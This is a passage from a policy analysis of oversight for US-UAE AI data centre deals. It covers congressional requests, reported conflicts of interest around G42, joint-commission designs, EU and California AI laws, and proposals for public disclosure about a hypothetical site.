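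In August 2026, 15 months after the announcement, two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, were still asking for the Emirati text. Their letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requested any agreement or memorandum with the UAE on export controls or diversion (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

They may have written to the wrong department. As ranking member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Meeks could obtain a non-binding text under the Act by writing to the Secretary of State, but not by writing to the Commerce Secretary. In April 2025 the ranking member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used this power to request American arrangements with El Salvador on detaining deportees, and the State Department supplied the diplomatic notes the next month. A similar request about the UAE would either produce the text or show that the two governments had written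 down little beyond their press statements.

### What Congress has asked, and the replies

Senators have questioned the Gulf deals since they were first announced. In May 2025, Elizabeth Warren, Chuck Schumer and other Democrats called them part of a "breathtaking rollback" of export controls (Export Compliance Daily, *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE Saudis*, 2025). In July, Warren and Republican Mike Rounds urged the administration to restore rules that discouraged American companies from moving critical AI infrastructure abroad (Export Compliance Daily, *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

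The Commerce and State Departments replied in 2025 that the deals would include safeguards and that foreign data centres would need US-approved operators, according to The Media Line's *Senate Democrats Warn Against AI Chip Deals With Gulf States*. Nvidia told the senators that companies would build the sites "securely on American technology". Neither reply gave legislators a way to check the safeguards.

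After the July 2026 rule, Warren sent Lutnick seven questions in a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She cited a Politico report that the White House had overruled warnings from career staff about diversion to China. She requested any analysis of that risk and asked whether the Defense, State and Energy Departments had objected. The administration's fullest public defence of the rule is still the notice that accompanied it.

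A ranking member's letter can embarrass an official, but it usually cannot compel an answer. A committee can issue a subpoena, but normally only with the majority party's support. Scrutiny is therefore weakest when the president's party controls Congress, unless a statute requires disclosure regardless of which party is in control.

### Financial ties between the negotiators

The case for disclosure is stronger because some of the people behind the UAE deals had business ties to each other. Four days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, agreed to pay about $500 million for a 49% stake in the Trump family's World Liberty Financial. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and another $31 million reportedly went to the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. These figures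 come from press reports collected in *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan staff report by Senate Banking Committee Democrats. The report adds that G42's chief executive and general counsel joined World Liberty's board.

The White House has denied any conflict of interest, saying that the president's children manage his assets in a trust. In February 2026 Trump told reporters that he had not known about the investment and that his sons handled the business. World Liberty has denied that the deal had anything to do with chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified that he had not discussed export limits on the UAE with the company or the president's family. According to Kamlager-Dove, Kessler did not say whether Lutnick had.

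The Democrats' report lists ten government actions that helped the UAE after the investment, but their timing alone does not show that the money caused them. One of them, the repeal of the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, also lifted chip limits for many other countries. The overlap of people and the secrecy of the purchase are better reasons for concern. An official who knows that the president's family has received money from G42's chairman may hesitate to report a breach by G42, even if nobody asks for a favour.

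The main federal criminal statute on conflicts of interest exempts the president, but Congress could require the administration to disclose, before an agreement takes effect, any payments in the previous five years between companies linked to the host country's leaders and the families of senior American officials. Officials with such ties should take no part in licensing, inspection or enforcement.

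The host has a conflict of interest too. Sheikh Tahnoon is also the UAE's national security adviser, so an Emirati security official who found a violation at a G42 site might have to report it to the person who controls the company. The Democrats also object that G42 announced its own "Assurance Compute Framework" under an American programme to secure the AI supply chain, which could let it influence the standards it has to meet. Recusal is hard to arrange in a state where one family holds both security and corporate posts, so oversight there depends more on people the host did not appoint.

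### Joint commissions

A joint commission could give such people a permanent role. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) proposes one for "digital embassies", which extend the idea of a data embassy to computing. The commission would regularly review audit results, major changes and telemetry (performance data that machines send automatically). Operators would log every request for access by the host state or a third party. They would also publish summary findings, with figures on reliability and how quickly they resolve incidents.

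The Forum does not say who would be on the commission or what happens if its members disagree. The Tony Blair Institute suggests no joint commission, but it asks governments to decide in advance who manages the relationship, who oversees providers and how to settle disputes. It also wants citizens of the guest country to know what their government keeps abroad, who can access it and what remedies they have. Neither proposal covers what to do if both governments would rather hide a problem.

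#### Japan's joint committee

Japan and the United States have run a joint committee on American bases since the 1950s. Each government has one representative, with deputies and staff. If the representatives cannot agree, they refer the matter to their governments, so either side can block a decision. The committee keeps its minutes secret unless both sides agree to release them.

The committee has been useful for procedures that both governments want. It helped settle who would try William Girard, and after the 2004 helicopter accident in Okinawa it adopted the guidelines for controlling crash sites. It has been much less effective at restraining American operations. In 1996 it agreed to limit night flights at two bases in Okinawa, except those the American forces considered necessary. Residents still complain about the noise, and Okinawa's elected government has no seat on the committee.

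Residents near foreign military bases have had only partial success in court. In 2017 a Japanese court ordered Japan's government to pay about ¥30 billion to some 22,000 people living near the US Kadena Air Base, but refused to stop night flights because Japan had no power to restrict them. People living near a data centre could be in the same position if the agreement left every decision to the two governments.

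#### A commission for the invented site

The two states could each appoint two members, one of them a technical expert, and jointly choose a non-voting chair from a third country. The operator and the developer would attend to answer questions but not vote. Members would need direct access to the sealed logs and the inspectors' full findings, because the operator could leave its own mistakes out of a summary.

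If the number of votes is even, the agreement must say what happens after a tie. The three-member panel proposed for shutdowns could settle most disputes, and a default would apply until the panel ruled.

| Subject of the tie | Default until the panel rules |
|---|---|
| Permission for military work or frontier training | The work does not start |
| Suspending a customer suspected of a breach | The account stays frozen for up to 14 days |
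| Renewing permission for ordinary work | The old permission continues |
| An inspector's request to read a log | The inspector reads it |
| The wording of the public report | Each side publishes its own version |

These defaults favour caution when a mistake would be hard to undo, and continuity otherwise. A state could still abuse them, for example by objecting to every training run to get a higher rent. The panel should therefore be able to award costs against a state that objects without a good reason.

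To make collusion harder, the chair should be able to publish a finding without either government's approval, after removing details that would endanger the site. Auditors from both legislatures should also be able to read the commission's records. In the United States, GAO could do this, since it already audits compliance with the Case-Zablocki Act every three years.

### Laws on AI developers

Some governments regulate AI developers wherever they train their models. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the company and its computers are elsewhere. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, which the hypothetical site would reach in a little over three days at the processor speed assumed earlier. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious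 risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and its "physical infrastructure", which would include a data centre in the Gulf.

California's SB 53, the source of the 10²⁶ threshold used earlier, covers developers that train models above that threshold. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and all must report critical safety incidents to the state. The threshold does not depend on where the chips are, so the law should cover a Californian company that trains a model in Abu Dhabi. A court could, however, limit how far a state law reaches.

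Both laws would miss some uses of a foreign site. A Gulf company that trained a model there and served only local customers could fall outside both. The laws also regulate the developer, so no one would learn from them what the site's other customers were doing with rented chips.

Enforcement relies heavily on documents. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. But neither can send officials into a data centre in another country without that country's consent. SB 53 also protects some of the developer's employees who report dangers, but probably not a technician who works for the operator in the host state.

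The commission could partly fill this gap by giving regulators signed records of how much computation a training run used and whether inspectors found security failures. The host-country agreement would have to allow this, and the home state might refuse if it expected a foreign regulator to use the records to fine one of its companies. Even then, the developer could agree in its contract to give its regulators the same evidence.

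### What the host's public should know

People who live near a data centre share their electricity and water with it, and may be in danger if another country attacks it. They therefore have a strong claim to know what it is used for, even if foreigners own everything inside. People in Bahrain could not judge Iran's allegation that Amazon's site there supported military operations, or object to such work, without knowing whether the site had military customers.

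Governments have good reasons to keep some facts secret. A floor plan would help an attacker, an inspection timetable would help a smuggler, and customers' names could reveal trade secrets or intelligence work. But keeping the site's general purpose secret protects it less, since Iran found Stargate UAE even though its location was not public.

Australia's experience with the Pine Gap station shows how secrecy can weaken a legislature. When a parliamentary committee reviewed an extension of the agreement in 1999, the government would not give it details of the station's work, so the committee had to ask an academic, Desmond Ball, to explain it. A host that keeps part of a compute agreement secret should let a few legislators with security clearance read all of it before they vote.

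The agreement for the invented site could divide the information as follows:

| Published | Open to cleared legislators and auditors | Restricted to those who need it |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement, apart from a security annex | The security annex | Encryption keys and guard plans |
| Owner, operator and main developer | Names of military and intelligence customers | Inspection dates before each visit |
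| Electricity and water use | Full inspection reports | Customers' data and model weights |
| Whether the site may do military work | Each approval of combat support | Details of current operations |
| Yearly shares of computing by type of use | The records behind those shares | |

The yearly figures could appear six months late so that they do not reveal a current training run or military operation. A host government that controls the press might still suppress them, so the agreement should require both governments and the commission's chair to publish the same figures. Residents could then compare the versions or find them on a foreign website.
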